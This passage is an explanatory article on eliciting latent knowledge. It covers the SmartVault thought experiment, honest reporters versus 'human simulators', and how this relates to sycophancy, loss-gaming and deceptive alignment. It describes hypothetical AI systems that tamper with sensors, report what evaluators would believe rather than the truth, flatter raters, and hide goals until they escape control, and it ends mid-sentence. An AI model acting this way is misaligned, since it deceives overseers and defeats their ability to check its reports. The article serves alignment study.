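# The human simulator in eliciting latent knowledge: pleasing evaluators as a problem of generalization

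## A security AI and the two ways it could answer questions

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that the people training it cannot observe. It is part of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The problem arises because a system that predicts the world better than its developers may know that something has gone badly wrong while its ordinary outputs show no sign of it.

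Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the problem its name and standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches alignment theory. They contrasted two ways a trained system might answer questions. A direct translator turns the system's own picture of the world into answers in human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the same evidence and gives that as its answer. Researchers still use both terms. For example, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models under oversight of varying quality, uses them to introduce ELK.

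"Latent" means hidden, but the 2021 report did not settle from whom. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a fact as latent when the party asking the questions cannot observe it directly. The AI may be unable to observe it directly either. The paper describes a drone that streams its camera picture and laser range readings to a human operator. The operator receives exactly the same data as the drone but cannot make sense of raw laser points, so the drone's software may have a much better estimate of the shape and distance of a nearby object. An AI can therefore know more than its overseers without having extra sensors.

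### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues set their example in the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has many sensors and actuators (devices that act on the building), which combine in complicated ways. The owner can watch the room through a camera but could not operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them.

The core of this AI is a predictor, which takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. A search procedure runs the predictor on many candidate sequences. Most of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, but a person can watch a predicted video and say whether the outcome looks good. The developers can train another model to imitate those judgments, and the search then picks the sequence whose predicted video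 that model scores highest.

The score depends only on the video, so a sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, can score as well as one that stops the thief. This is sensor tampering, which means making the sensors show a good outcome whatever has really happened. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account, gives the example of a photo of the diamond taped over the lens. The AI it describes is trained by reward and punishment, whereas the SmartVault searches over predicted outcomes. The incentive is the same in both designs, because a process that selects for good-looking footage will also select for faked footage when it can find some.

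Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible, but they do not want to depend on it because a sufficiently capable planner might get around any set of sensors. They also see something dangerous and unstable in a vault whose owner must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. The owner could instead refuse to use any system that picks plans nobody understands, but Christiano and colleagues worry that if such systems work very well, commercial incentives will lead someone to build them anyway.

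### Adding a reporter, and training it

The alternative relies on the predictor already containing the information the owner needs. Suppose it correctly forecasts that, after a long and peculiar sequence of actions, the camera will show a diamond even though the real one is in a thief's bag. It could hardly get that forecast right unless its internal computation somewhere reflected whatever made the camera image differ from the room.

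To extract this information, the developers attach a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as working in two stages, one that infers what is happening and one that renders the result as video. The reporter is a new branch (a "head") that shares the first stage and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter were honest, an answer of "no" would be reason enough for the owner to reject the plan, even without understanding the plan or how the tampering worked.

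The reporter learns to answer questions by training on examples. Each example pairs a scene and a question with a label, the answer that an evaluator supplies or approves. The loss measures how far the reporter's answers are from the labels, and is zero for a perfect match. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the reporter's internal numbers in small steps that lower the loss.

A label is distinct from ground truth, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as what actually happened. The loss in the SmartVault compares the reporter's answers only with labels, not with the actual state of the room. The glossary defines "generalization" as a model's ability to make correct predictions on data it has not seen before. In discussions of ELK, the word covers whatever a trained model does on inputs unlike its training examples, right or wrong, so a reporter can generalize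 competently to the wrong behaviour.

The developers would most like answers about scenes that baffle people, but nobody can reliably label those scenes. Christiano and colleagues therefore begin with a "baseline strategy" of training the reporter only on scenes that people fully understand. One way to collect such scenes is to let a weak AI operate the vault, so that a person who watches the video and reads the list of actions can tell everything that happened. The weak AI may sometimes try to tamper with the camera, but only in ways that are obvious to the evaluators. After training, the developers ask about scenes that people do not understand and hope that the reporter stays honest.

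*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls this hope initially plausible, because the predictor already has an understanding of the scene, and putting it into words may be the most natural way to answer. The report then looks for a situation where the hope fails.

### A test case with two Bayes nets

In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", one plausible situation in which a training strategy fails is enough to count against it, even if that exact situation is unlikely. Describing such a situation requires specifying how the predictor works inside and how people arrive at their answers. The paper assumes that the predictor and people each reason with a Bayes net.

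A Bayes net is a diagram of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Each dependence has probabilities attached. Inference is the use of the net to calculate probabilities for the unknown variables from the values of the known ones.

The predictor's net contains the first part of the video, the action sequence, the second part of the video, and a very large number of other variables, which may range from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a wire. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, computes the joint probabilities of everything else, and outputs its probabilities for the second part of the video. If it forecasts a picture of a diamond because a thief will doctor the camera, the probabilities it computed must include the doctoring.

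The human evaluator has a different net. In training, the evaluator sees both parts of the video and the action sequence, holds those fixed, infers everything else, and answers each question from the relevant variables.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can mislead an evaluator who applies the rules of probability correctly. The evaluator reads a harmless-looking list of actions and, before watching the outcome, gives a 90% chance that the diamond stays put and the camera works, a 9.9% chance of a theft in plain view, and a 0.1% chance of a theft hidden by a faked picture. The second part of the video shows the diamond, which rules out a theft in plain view. The remaining odds are 90 to 0.1, so the evaluator is now about 99.9% confident that the diamond is safe. The predictor also applies the rules correctly to the same footage and actions, but its net has a variable for a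 wire that one of the actions shorts out, so it puts nearly all of its probability on the faked picture.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges that a trained network is unlikely to reason with a single clean Bayes net. A real network will mix heuristics, special-purpose models and perhaps methods nobody has thought of. The report uses the simple case because some of a real network's reasoning might well resemble inference in a Bayes net, and because it would be strange for a method to work on messy predictors but fail on this clean one. If anything, according to the report, the messiness will probably make honest reporting harder.

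### The two reporters defined

The direct translator converts the values that the predictor has worked out into values for the variables in the human net. The human net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with possible values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a separate variable for what is at each point in space. The conversion searches these points for the diamond and checks which of the human options covers its location. The reporter then answers from the human variables, as a person with those beliefs would.

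The human simulator reads only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part from the predictor. It then runs the human's inference on them and answers as the person would. It ignores everything else the predictor worked out, including the shorted wire. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes the translator as filling the human net with what a person should believe, and the simulator as filling it with what a person would believe after seeing that video and those actions.

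Christiano had worked out a notation for this earlier in 2021. Let s stand for a history of the world as the human conceives of it, for instance a set of solid objects and how they move. P gives the probability that the human assigns to each history, and O(s) is what the human would observe if s took place. Answer(q, p) is the answer to question q for someone whose beliefs are p. An idealized human who has made observations w answers question q with

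Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = w)).

The vertical bar means "given that". The human discards every history that would not have produced w, rescales the probabilities of the rest, and answers from those.

The predictor has its own versions, marked with a prime. Its histories s′ may be in terms foreign to people, and O′(s′) is the footage, with the actions, that s′ would produce. Finally, let c be the correspondence that turns a history in the predictor's terms into one in human terms. For a history s′ that the predictor has worked out, the two reporters are:

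Direct translator: Answer(q, c(s′))

Human simulator: Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)))

(Usually the predictor is uncertain and spreads its probability over many histories. The correspondence c then carries each of them across with its weight.)

The direct translator converts s′ straight into human terms. The human simulator first reduces s′ to footage, then uses human beliefs to infer from it what probably happened. This reduction loses information. A history in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has taken it and the picture is faked can yield identical footage, and a reporter that works from footage alone must then give identical answers. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's account of a contest for solutions, sets out these two cases in a table. Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers "yes" in both cases, while the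 direct translator answers "yes" if it is safe and "no" if it is gone.

Christiano and colleagues have no general way to specify the c in these definitions, and no general argument that it must exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's net and the human's net both make good predictions because each somehow corresponds to reality, so c should amount to going from the predictor's terms to reality and from reality to human terms. The Alignment Research Center named learning this mapping as the core difficulty when it announced the work in *ARC's first technical report*.

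For a toy universe, though, they can write c down. The universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between alive and dead according to a few fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The human inhabitants see only counts of live cells over large blocks of the grid, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that is five cells in size and drifts diagonally. Suppose someone asks how likely such an object is to be at a certain place at a certain time. The translator looks up the cell pattern that makes up the object, then adds up the probabilities of all the histories in the predictor's distribution that contain that pattern at that place and time. The simulator converts each history into counts, works out what the inhabitants would infer from those counts, and adds up the probability they would give to the object being there. Each reporter takes only a few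 lines of code.

### Why the two have the same loss

The training set has n questions, and yᵢ is the label on question i. The reporter answers question i with aᵢ, and the total loss is the sum of ℓ(aᵢ, yᵢ) over all the questions, where ℓ is zero when the answer agrees with the label.

People provide the labels, so for an idealized evaluator yᵢ = Answer(qᵢ, P(s | O(s) = wᵢ)), where wᵢ is the footage the evaluator saw. During training, the reporter works from the predictor's state after the predictor has also received the real second part of the video. The footage O′(s′ᵢ) that the human simulator uses is therefore the same as wᵢ. The simulator applies the same formula to the same input, so it always gets yᵢ and its loss is zero, whether or not the labels are true.

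Suppose every label is correct and the predictor has correctly worked out what happened in every training scene. Then Answer(qᵢ, c(s′ᵢ)) is the true answer, yᵢ, so the direct translator's loss is also zero.

Gradient descent works by lowering the loss, and here the loss is the same for both. The baseline strategy itself brings about the tie. Keeping to scenes that people fully understand is what makes the labels reliable, and it also removes every scene on which the two reporters would have disagreed. Which of them training finds must then depend on something other than the labels. It could be the inductive bias of the training method, meaning its tendency to find one solution rather than another when both fit the data, or a penalty that the developers add to the loss. Christiano and colleagues say only that the outcome is not obvious. (Mistakes in the labels would break the tie in the simulator's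 favour, since it reproduces them.)

The same problem can arise without cameras. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether pieces of computer code are correct. Even if the engineer labels every training example correctly, the model may learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. Both policies are optimal in training, but they give different answers about code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to catch. Friedl and colleagues call the policy that copies the engineer an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator need not be a person.

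### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A weak AI operates the vault through 1,000 training scenes, and after each one an evaluator answers "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" In 940 scenes the diamond stays there. In the other 60 a thief takes it, and in 20 of those the camera shows the weak AI's clumsy attempt to cover the lens. The evaluator labels all 1,000 scenes correctly. The direct translator and the human simulator both answer "yes" for the 940 scenes and "no" for the 60, so both finish training with zero loss.

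The developers now switch to a much stronger search, which finds 100 new plans. For each plan, the most likely predicted video shows the diamond on its pedestal. Ninety of the plans would stop the thief. The other ten would let the thief take the diamond and feed the camera a stored picture in a way that no evaluator would recognize as tampering.

| Scenes | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
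| 1,000 training scenes | all correct | all correct |
| 90 sound plans | "yes" to all, correct | "yes" to all, correct |
| 10 tampered plans | "yes" to all, wrong | "no" to all, correct |

The simulator is right on 90% of the new plans. If a plan were chosen at random, the risk of a wrong answer would be one in ten. But the vault uses the plan with the highest score, so the risk can be higher.

Suppose the search scores each plan by the probability that the video shows the diamond and the reporter answers "yes". Stopping a real thief is hard, so assume each sound plan has a 3% chance of letting the thief get away in plain view, which gives it a score of 0.97. Holding a stored picture on a screen is easier, so assume the picture has only a 0.1% chance of failing in each tampered plan. With the human simulator as reporter, a tampered plan scores 0.999. The ten tampered plans therefore rank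 highest, the vault carries out one of them, and the diamond is stolen.

With the direct translator as reporter, the tampered plans score close to zero, because the answer to the question is "no" however good the picture looks. The highest-scoring plan is a sound one with a score of 0.97, and the diamond actually has a 97% chance of surviving under that plan.

So the human simulator adds no protection against hidden tampering. It approves plans whose footage would satisfy a person, and the owner already had the footage. A stronger search makes things worse because it can consider more plans, so it is more likely to find one whose footage no evaluator can fault. Christiano and colleagues likewise conclude that if the baseline strategy produces the human simulator, the SmartVault again has an incentive to tamper with its sensors wherever tampering would fool people.

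### What counts as a clear failure

A reporter can give a wrong answer without withholding anything. The thief might have fooled the predictor too, in which case even a perfect translator would pass on the mistake. Christiano and colleagues therefore accept a counterexample to a training strategy only if the model understands the question, its answer is unambiguously wrong, and it knows that the answer is wrong.

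"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that a model understands a question well enough if it can predict how people would answer practically any hypothetical question about what its words mean. A model that can do this for "diamond" and "still in the room" should be able to interpret a question about whether the diamond is still in the room.

An unambiguously wrong answer usually concerns a clear-cut case of something concrete and easy to understand. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the real one has plainly stolen it. If someone instead replaced the diamond's atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms over many years, nobody could say with confidence whether it was still the same diamond, so neither answer from a reporter would count as unambiguously wrong.

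Knowledge is the hardest of the conditions to define, and researchers disagree about what it means for a neural network to know something. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives no formal definition and focuses on cases where nobody would dispute that the model knows. The most convincing are those in which a model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event but answers that the event did not occur.

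"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls the problem under these restrictions "narrow" ELK. It leaves out a good deal, and two borderline cases show its limits. In the first, an AI represents the world as constantly shifting physical fields and has no notion of a chair as a lasting thing. Asked whether this is the same chair as a minute ago, it should still say "yes" if nobody has touched the chair. If someone has secretly replaced it with an identical one, "yes" is a clear failure, even if the swap relied on physics that no human understands. In the second, overseers believe that bad air, or "miasma", causes influenza, and they ask an AI that models viruses whether miasma was present at a party. Their concept is too poor to give the question a definite answer, and the report would not count the case as a counterexample.

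The goal in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is for a reporter to be right about why the footage looks normal. People watching an ordinary scene assume that the things on the screen are there, that nothing unusual has happened to them, and that the camera is recording them. A narrow solution has to distinguish this explanation from others that would produce the same picture. It doesn't have to explain how the tampering worked. Even "it just happened by chance" would be acceptable as an account of the details, as long as the reporter doesn't claim that the ordinary explanation is true.

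The ten wrong answers in the worked example are clear failures by this standard. The question uses everyday words, the thief has the diamond, and the predictor could forecast the false picture on the screen only by tracking the tampering that produced it.

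## How telling evaluators what they want to hear became a question about generalization

In the SmartVault example, the human simulator's wrong answers were all good news for the owner, so it is natural to describe it as telling people what they want to hear. Researchers had worried about AI systems doing this well before the ELK report. At first they asked what goal an AI would learn from human feedback. By the end of 2021, they were asking which of two rules training would find when both fit the training data equally well, a question that applies even to an AI with no goals.

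### Strawberries and a labelling button

*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes an AI whose task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. To teach it what a strawberry is, one person puts various objects on the pedestal. A second person, User2, watches and provides the labels by pressing a button whenever she sees a strawberry there.

Each button press comes at the end of a chain of causes. A strawberry grows on a farm, someone carries it to the pedestal, User2 sees it, she judges it to be a strawberry, and she presses the button. The developers want the AI to learn the concept of a strawberry. But it could also sort the training cases correctly by learning the concept of a thing that makes User2 think she sees a strawberry, or of any event that ends with a button press. An AI that had learned one of these other concepts could complete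 its task with a realistic plastic strawberry, or with a small robot that presses the button.

Yudkowsky expected concepts late in the chain to fit the labels better than the intended one. Suppose User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. A good enough model of what leads to a button press would explain that label, while facts about strawberries would not. The model would also get the ordinary cases right, because a strawberry on the pedestal is one of the things that lead to a press. He concluded that for a sufficiently intelligent system, the most accurate model of the labels will always include User2. The failure might also appear late, because an AI that doesn't yet understand User2's psychology has to rely mostly on the strawberry to predict the labels, and so could behave well throughout development.

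Letting the AI test its guesses by experiment makes this worse. If it puts out a plastic strawberry to learn whether that counts, User2 presses the button, which supports the wrong concept.

Yudkowsky thought developers might be able to solve the problem by requiring the learned link between strawberries and labels to bypass the AI's model of User2. But he worried that the excluded information would return in another form, for instance as a description of the object so elaborate that it amounted to a model of how User2 would react to it.

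### From goals to answers

*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) applied a similar worry to question answering. Its example is a model that predicts what someone named Alice will say next. The model's trainers can check those predictions against what she says, but they cannot check an answer to "What is Alice thinking?", even though the model may represent her thoughts in detail to predict her words. Christiano called a fact accessible if the trainers could check it themselves, or if the simplest model that supplied the checkable facts would also supply this one, and inaccessible otherwise. You can check what your financial statement says, but how much money you really have may be inaccessible.

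The trainers could reward correct answers where they can check, and answers that are at least plausible and consistent where they can't. This would weed out a model that talks nonsense about Alice's thoughts, but not one that works out which answer will score best and gives it. Christiano called this the instrumental policy. In effect, it replaces every question with one about which answer would most please the trainers. That question is always accessible, because the trainers produce the scores. A weak model would follow the policy badly because it wouldn't understand well how they score. Christiano expected the instrumental policy to score at least as well as honesty once a model was roughly as capable as a person.

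In 2021 Christiano simplified the problem. Developers train an AI to do a job, such as making money, and also to answer questions about the world. The training includes only questions that people can answer reliably. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, its developers want it to tell them about the merger. Christiano called answering honestly the intended policy. The AI might instead learn to predict how a human would answer.

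These two policies give different answers to questions that people could not have answered on their own. Suppose the AI can forecast from its model of the world that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow. Under the intended policy, the AI reports the blackmail when asked. If the blackmailer would have deceived the people who write the training answers, an AI that predicts what those people would say leaves the blackmail out.

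At this point, predicting human answers was only one form of the instrumental policy. Christiano noted that if developers scored answers by a standard other than agreement with people, a model might learn to game that standard instead. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, he considered keeping facts about people from an AI so that it could not predict what they would say. He found that the AI could still convert its own picture of the world into observations and infer, in human terms, what is happening, because the question-and-answer examples already reveal enough about how people picture the world. This method is very nearly the human simulator.

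Another 2021 post, Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, proposed studying the question with the language models of the time. Trainers would start with a model that has learned to predict both English and French text, and train it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They can check answers about grammar in a textbook and about the meanings of words in a dictionary, but the experiment assumes they can't check answers about tone. The model must know something about tone, since tone affects which words come next. After the model is trained on grammar and meaning, bilingual speakers would grade its answers about tone.

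Most tests of generalization don't distinguish between a model that fails to understand new material and one that understands it but doesn't report what it understands. Christiano chose cases where the understanding plainly carries over, so that only the reporting is in doubt. He also suggested training the model to give plausible answers about tone, so that it would end up either answering truthfully or bluffing convincingly. He put the chance of a strong positive result at perhaps 50%. He did not expect models like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to follow the instrumental policy, and thought that if they failed, it would be for more mundane reasons.

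### Saints, sycophants and schemers

Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (September 2021) illustrated the problem with an analogy. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials that the child invents. Some applicants are saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Some are sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. Others are schemers, who want the company for their own purposes. The child stands for the people who train a powerful model, and the hiring stands for training.

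The child could hire the applicant whose decisions are most like the child's own. That applicant may be an adult who always does what an eight-year-old would do, in which case the company probably fails. Cotra counts this person as a sycophant. Of her examples, this one is closest to a human simulator, because the applicant replaces their own judgment with the evaluator's.

In Cotra's more extreme examples of sycophantic AI, a model that gives financial advice might put customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look superb, and a biotechnology model might secretly release pathogens so that it can quickly supply the cures. If people later discovered and punished such behaviour, Cotra points out, they could not easily tell whether they had produced a saint or a sycophant that hid its behaviour better. *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, a later summary of her views, describes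 all three types as producing the same output in training.

Cotra also gave an example in which two rules fit the training data equally well and neither involves a motive. A neural network is trained on many red objects of one shape, all labelled "thneebs". It is then shown an object of that shape in another colour and a red object of another shape. Most people would call the first a thneeb, but researchers have found that neural networks usually go by colour and would pick the second. A network that recognizes red labels every training example correctly, so the loss doesn't favour recognizing shape instead.

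### The 2021 report and a popular account

The ELK report kept Christiano's contrast between honest answers and predicted human answers but changed how the bad reporter works. His earlier posts had mostly imagined a reporter that borrows the predictor's existing model of people, and Christiano and colleagues think Yudkowsky implicitly imagined the same thing. In the report, the human simulator can model people by itself, whether or not the predictor does. Preventing the reporter from borrowing the predictor's model would not rule out this kind of simulator. The example also applies to predictors of things that have nothing to do with people.

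Christiano and colleagues describe Yudkowsky's problem as essentially the same counterexample as theirs, but he was mainly concerned with mistakes in the labels, which they set aside. They see several promising ways to reduce or tolerate such mistakes, and they expect that a method that favoured honesty given perfect labels would still favour it if a small number were wrong. Their version is harder to dismiss because more careful labelling would not solve it.

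Scott Alexander brought the argument to a wider audience in July 2022 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In his example, someone asks a language model what happens if you break a mirror, and it answers that you get seven years of bad luck, because text about broken mirrors often continues that way. Its trainers mark this answer wrong and an accurate one right, and do the same for many other questions. Both telling the truth and saying what the questioner thinks is true fit all of their marks. Alexander wrote that if the marks contain no mistakes, the machine might as well flip a coin to choose between the two.

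He linked the vault to chatbots that people could already use, but he also blurred the distinction between matching a trainer's beliefs and pleasing a user. In a joke dialogue, someone asks his imagined model for a superintelligent insight, and it replies that the person's outgroup causes all problems. The answer flatters the person's prejudice, but that person also trained the model, so readers can't tell which of the two the model is doing.

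### What the human simulator makes precise

When a human simulator tells people what they want to hear, those people are the evaluators, because only their judgments enter the loss. The owner of the vault may not be one of them. If hired staff labelled all the scenes, the simulator answers the owner with what a member of that staff would believe, even when the owner knows better.

The definition also replaces what evaluators want to hear with what they would believe after seeing the footage and the actions. Even evaluators who want only the truth can label as true only what they believe, so their good intentions don't help them tell the two reporters apart.

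When the predictor has correctly worked out what happened, the two reporters differ only on questions that the evaluator would get wrong. This makes the human simulator hard to detect. A tester needs questions with known answers, but both reporters answer correctly whenever the evaluator would. The tester therefore has to know something that the simulated person does not, as the bilingual speakers do in Christiano's French experiment.

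As with the thneebs, the tie in training is enough to explain the wrong answers. The reporter doesn't have to prefer false answers, or have any preferences at all.

Three invented scenes show how much this differs from flattery. In each, the question is whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The last column describes a "pleaser", a reporter that always gives the answer the owner most wants to be true.

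| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator | Pleaser |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | "no" | "no" | "yes" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a faked picture | "no" | "yes" | "yes" |
| The diamond is safe, but a hidden camera fault shows an empty pedestal | "yes" | "no" | "yes" |

In the third scene, the human simulator reports a theft that never happened, because an evaluator would believe there had been one. The pleaser correctly reports no theft, but only by luck. It would do badly in training because it would give the wrong answer for every scene with a theft.

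### Flattery, agreement and pleasant answers

A pleaser can do well in training if the evaluators reward pleasant answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that writers rate an AI's comments on their own stories from 1 to 10. They give a 6 to an accurate comment that a story is dull and a 9 to a comment that calls it gripping. An honest commentator now scores lower than a flatterer on the training data, so inductive bias isn't needed to choose between them. Some of the writers may even know that their stories are dull, in which case the higher-rated comment is not what the evaluator believes.

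Anyone who reads the comments next to the stories during training can see this kind of flattery. The developers could remove much of the incentive for it by having strangers rate the comments. That change would not stop a human simulator, which would report what the strangers believe.

Agreeing with a user's stated opinion is also different from simulating an evaluator. Suppose a user tells a medical chatbot that she thinks a certain drug is harmless, and the chatbot agrees. Her opinion did not determine the training loss. If doctors who considered the drug harmful labelled the training answers, a simulation of those doctors would tell her she was wrong. A chatbot could instead learn a habit of agreeing, without modelling what a person would conclude from the evidence, and then it might agree with two users who hold opposite opinions about the same facts. A human simulator that starts from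 the same evidence gives both users the same answer, unless the evaluators also see the user's opinion and are swayed by it. The simulator then copies that effect too.

### Gaming the loss and deceptive alignment

Yudkowsky's chain of causes also helps distinguish the instrumental policy from the other two. A direct translator reports on the strawberry, a human simulator reports what User2 believes, and an instrumental policy tries to get User2 to press the button. The human simulator and the instrumental policy give the same answers as long as User2 presses the button exactly when she believes she sees a strawberry.

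An instrumental policy and a human simulator would answer differently if the scoring changed. Suppose the vault's developers start scoring answers against a second camera that the original evaluators never saw, and the AI detects the change. An instrumental policy would switch to the truth about anything the second camera could reveal, because true answers now get the lowest loss. A human simulator whose inference is already fixed would keep reporting what a person would believe from the first camera, at least until further training changed it. The instrumental policy therefore needs some knowledge of how answers are scored, while the human simulator needs only a procedure for predicting what people would believe from the footage.

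Deceptive alignment requires still more, because the AI must behave well in training in order to keep a goal of its own and act on it later. Cotra's schemers fit this description, and she explains how one might arise in a model that designs drugs. Early in training, a better understanding of physics and chemistry nearly always leads to better drugs, so the model develops a drive to understand them. Later it learns enough about the world to realize that it is a model in training, and that people would train the drive away if it pursued physics openly. From then on it designs drugs exactly as its trainers wish, until they can no longer control it. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* adopts Cotra's three types and equates deceptive alignment only with the schemers, not the sycophants.

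Christiano made much the same distinction. He called the instrumental policy closely related to deceptive alignment, but he was often thinking of models that pursue a low loss for its own sake rather than to gain influence. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* he added that such a model does not need a long-term plan or an understanding of how training will change it. He therefore expected simple forms of the instrumental policy to appear much earlier than deceptive alignment, and to be easier to study.

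According to *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, language models in practice behave in ways that look dishonest but seem to lack the coherent motive a dishonest person would have. This fits the idea that wrong answers can come from how a model generalizes.

These distinctions are less clear for very capable models. Christiano and colleagues think that a powerful model that reasons about how to get a low loss would probably know whether a given question could have come up in training. Its answers to questions that could not have come up might go wrong in ways that have nothing to do with human beliefs. They left this case for later work and wrote that they had very little idea how hard it would be. A schemer could also choose to answer exactly as a human simulator would, so answers that match human beliefs do not rule out a schemer.

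### Whether the human simulator is the core of sycophancy

The people who developed the idea of the human simulator gave some reason to treat it and sycophancy as the same problem. Christiano described the instrumental policy as learning to "tell humans what they want to hear", and Cotra's sycophants include the adult who decides everything as the child would. Also, if vain or impatient evaluators were replaced with people who want only the truth, the incentive to flatter them would go away, but answers could still follow the evaluators' beliefs instead of the facts. On this reading, the human simulator is the sycophancy that remains under the best possible evaluators, and flattery is an extra problem that appears when evaluators are worse.

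On the other reading, flattery and the human simulator produce similar results but have different causes. Training favors flattery because evaluators reward it, whereas the human simulator only scores as well as honest answering. Flattery is visible in the training data, and better ratings can reduce it. The human simulator is not visible there, and its answers can be blunt, as when it reports a theft that did not happen.

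The first reading holds for sycophancy in Cotra's broad sense, which covers anything done to win approval. The second is safer for judging evidence about actual models. A chatbot that praises bad stories has probably learned what its raters liked, which is weak evidence about which reporter training would find if the labels were correct and the direct translator and the human simulator fit them equally well. A lack of flattery doesn't show that a model is honest, either. Developers could train a chatbot to stop flattering anyone and still have a human simulator, which would report all the thefts a person could have noticed but no others.

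## The case that training on reliable answers produces honesty

Many machine-learning researchers in 2021 expected something like the baseline strategy to work. After discussing alignment with people in the field for about seven years, Christiano had the impression that a large share of the optimists expected to find some way to make capable models report their beliefs honestly instead of gaming the loss. A commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* called this position "optimism about generalization". On this view, nobody will be able to train an AI directly on some very important decisions, but what it learns from feedback on easier decisions will carry over to them.

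Christiano and colleagues found the baseline plausible at first sight. They thought that optimists about alignment seemed to assume one of two things. Some assumed that ELK would be easy even for arbitrarily intelligent AIs, either because the baseline would generalize or because another method would work in practice. Others accepted that ELK would be a problem for superintelligent AIs but expected people to get by with weaker ones, which could then help with the remaining problems. Nobody they had spoken to thought both that ELK would be a real problem and that people could safely leave it unsolved. Leaving it unsolved would mean, for example, trusting AIs to build a factory in Tanzania without being able to tell whether it was making drones to kill everyone.

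Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK has a worst-case solution, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture, though his co-authors had different views. Most optimists had an easier target in mind. A worst-case solution has to work however training shapes the AI's internal reasoning, whereas the baseline could fail that test and still work for every AI that anyone actually builds. The authors had at first thought that the core of the problem was to find any loss that was lower for the direct translator than for the human simulator. By the time they published, several of their ideas seemed to handle the simplest version of that problem, and they were no longer sure that there was any fundamental difficulty.

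### Looking up the answer

One argument is that answering honestly should take less work than simulating a human. The predictor has already inferred what produced the footage, so a direct translator only has to find the relevant part of that result and convert it into an answer. A human simulator has to run a person's inference from scratch, which may involve the whole human net even when the question is about a single variable. It also needs a full model of how people connect their concepts, while the translator only needs a way to recognize each concept in the predictor's terms. If training tends to produce whichever solution takes less work when two fit the data equally well, it should produce the translator. The translator's advantage might grow as predictors improve, because a better predictor has done more work that the reporter can reuse.

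But a predictor that forecasts human behaviour already contains a model of people, and a human simulator can reuse that model. Christiano and colleagues also point out that translation may become more complicated as the predictor's net grows, while the human net stays the same size.

*Some thoughts on human abstractions* recounts another reason to think the translator is simple, from the machine-learning researcher Collin Burns. If a list of correct answers to questions that are too hard for people would be enough to distinguish what is true from what people think is true, the translator can't need a description much longer than the list. A list of 1,000 yes-or-no answers takes up only 1,000 bits, which is tiny next to a large neural network. The argument requires only that the list exist, so it works even if nobody knows the answers, but it doesn't give developers a way to find the translator.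 They don't have the list to train on, and gradient descent won't necessarily find a solution just because it has a short description.

### Plain questions may be enough

Optimists can also point out that narrow ELK covers only plain questions about the outside world, so the AI doesn't have to settle a philosophical dispute or describe its own motives.

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that honest answers to questions this simple would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want until later. As long as things are going well, it is obvious whether people are alive and healthy, so if that has become a borderline question, something has already gone wrong.

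Christiano and colleagues sketch how an AI could choose its actions this way. A person compares possible versions of themselves a day from now and picks the one they would most trust to make decisions. For example, they might prefer a version who has eaten to one who missed a meal. The chosen version then picks a successor in the same way, and so on for many steps. The AI predicts all these choices and takes the action that the last and presumably wisest person in the chain would like best. Small errors could add up, but Christiano and colleagues note that people run much the same risk when they decide from day to day who to become, with or without AI.

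If this is right, the reporter has less to translate, but that doesn't make training more likely to produce the translator. The human simulator gets simple questions wrong too.

### Natural abstractions

The translation would be easier if the predictor already used concepts like "diamond". The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a general reason to expect that it would. He defines an abstraction as a summary of the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are such summaries, and that many different kinds of minds and machines will arrive at roughly the same ones. If this is true of large neural networks, it limits how hard the translation can be, and *Evaluate the extent to which large language models have natural abstractions* concludes that the hard case of ELK would not arise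 in practice.

Wentworth applied the idea to the vault in *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK*. Let X₁ to Xₙ be the frames of the video, with probabilities taken from the predictor. The aim is to find a summary F, simpler than the whole video, that accounts for nearly everything the frames have in common. For most pairs of frames i and j, this means that

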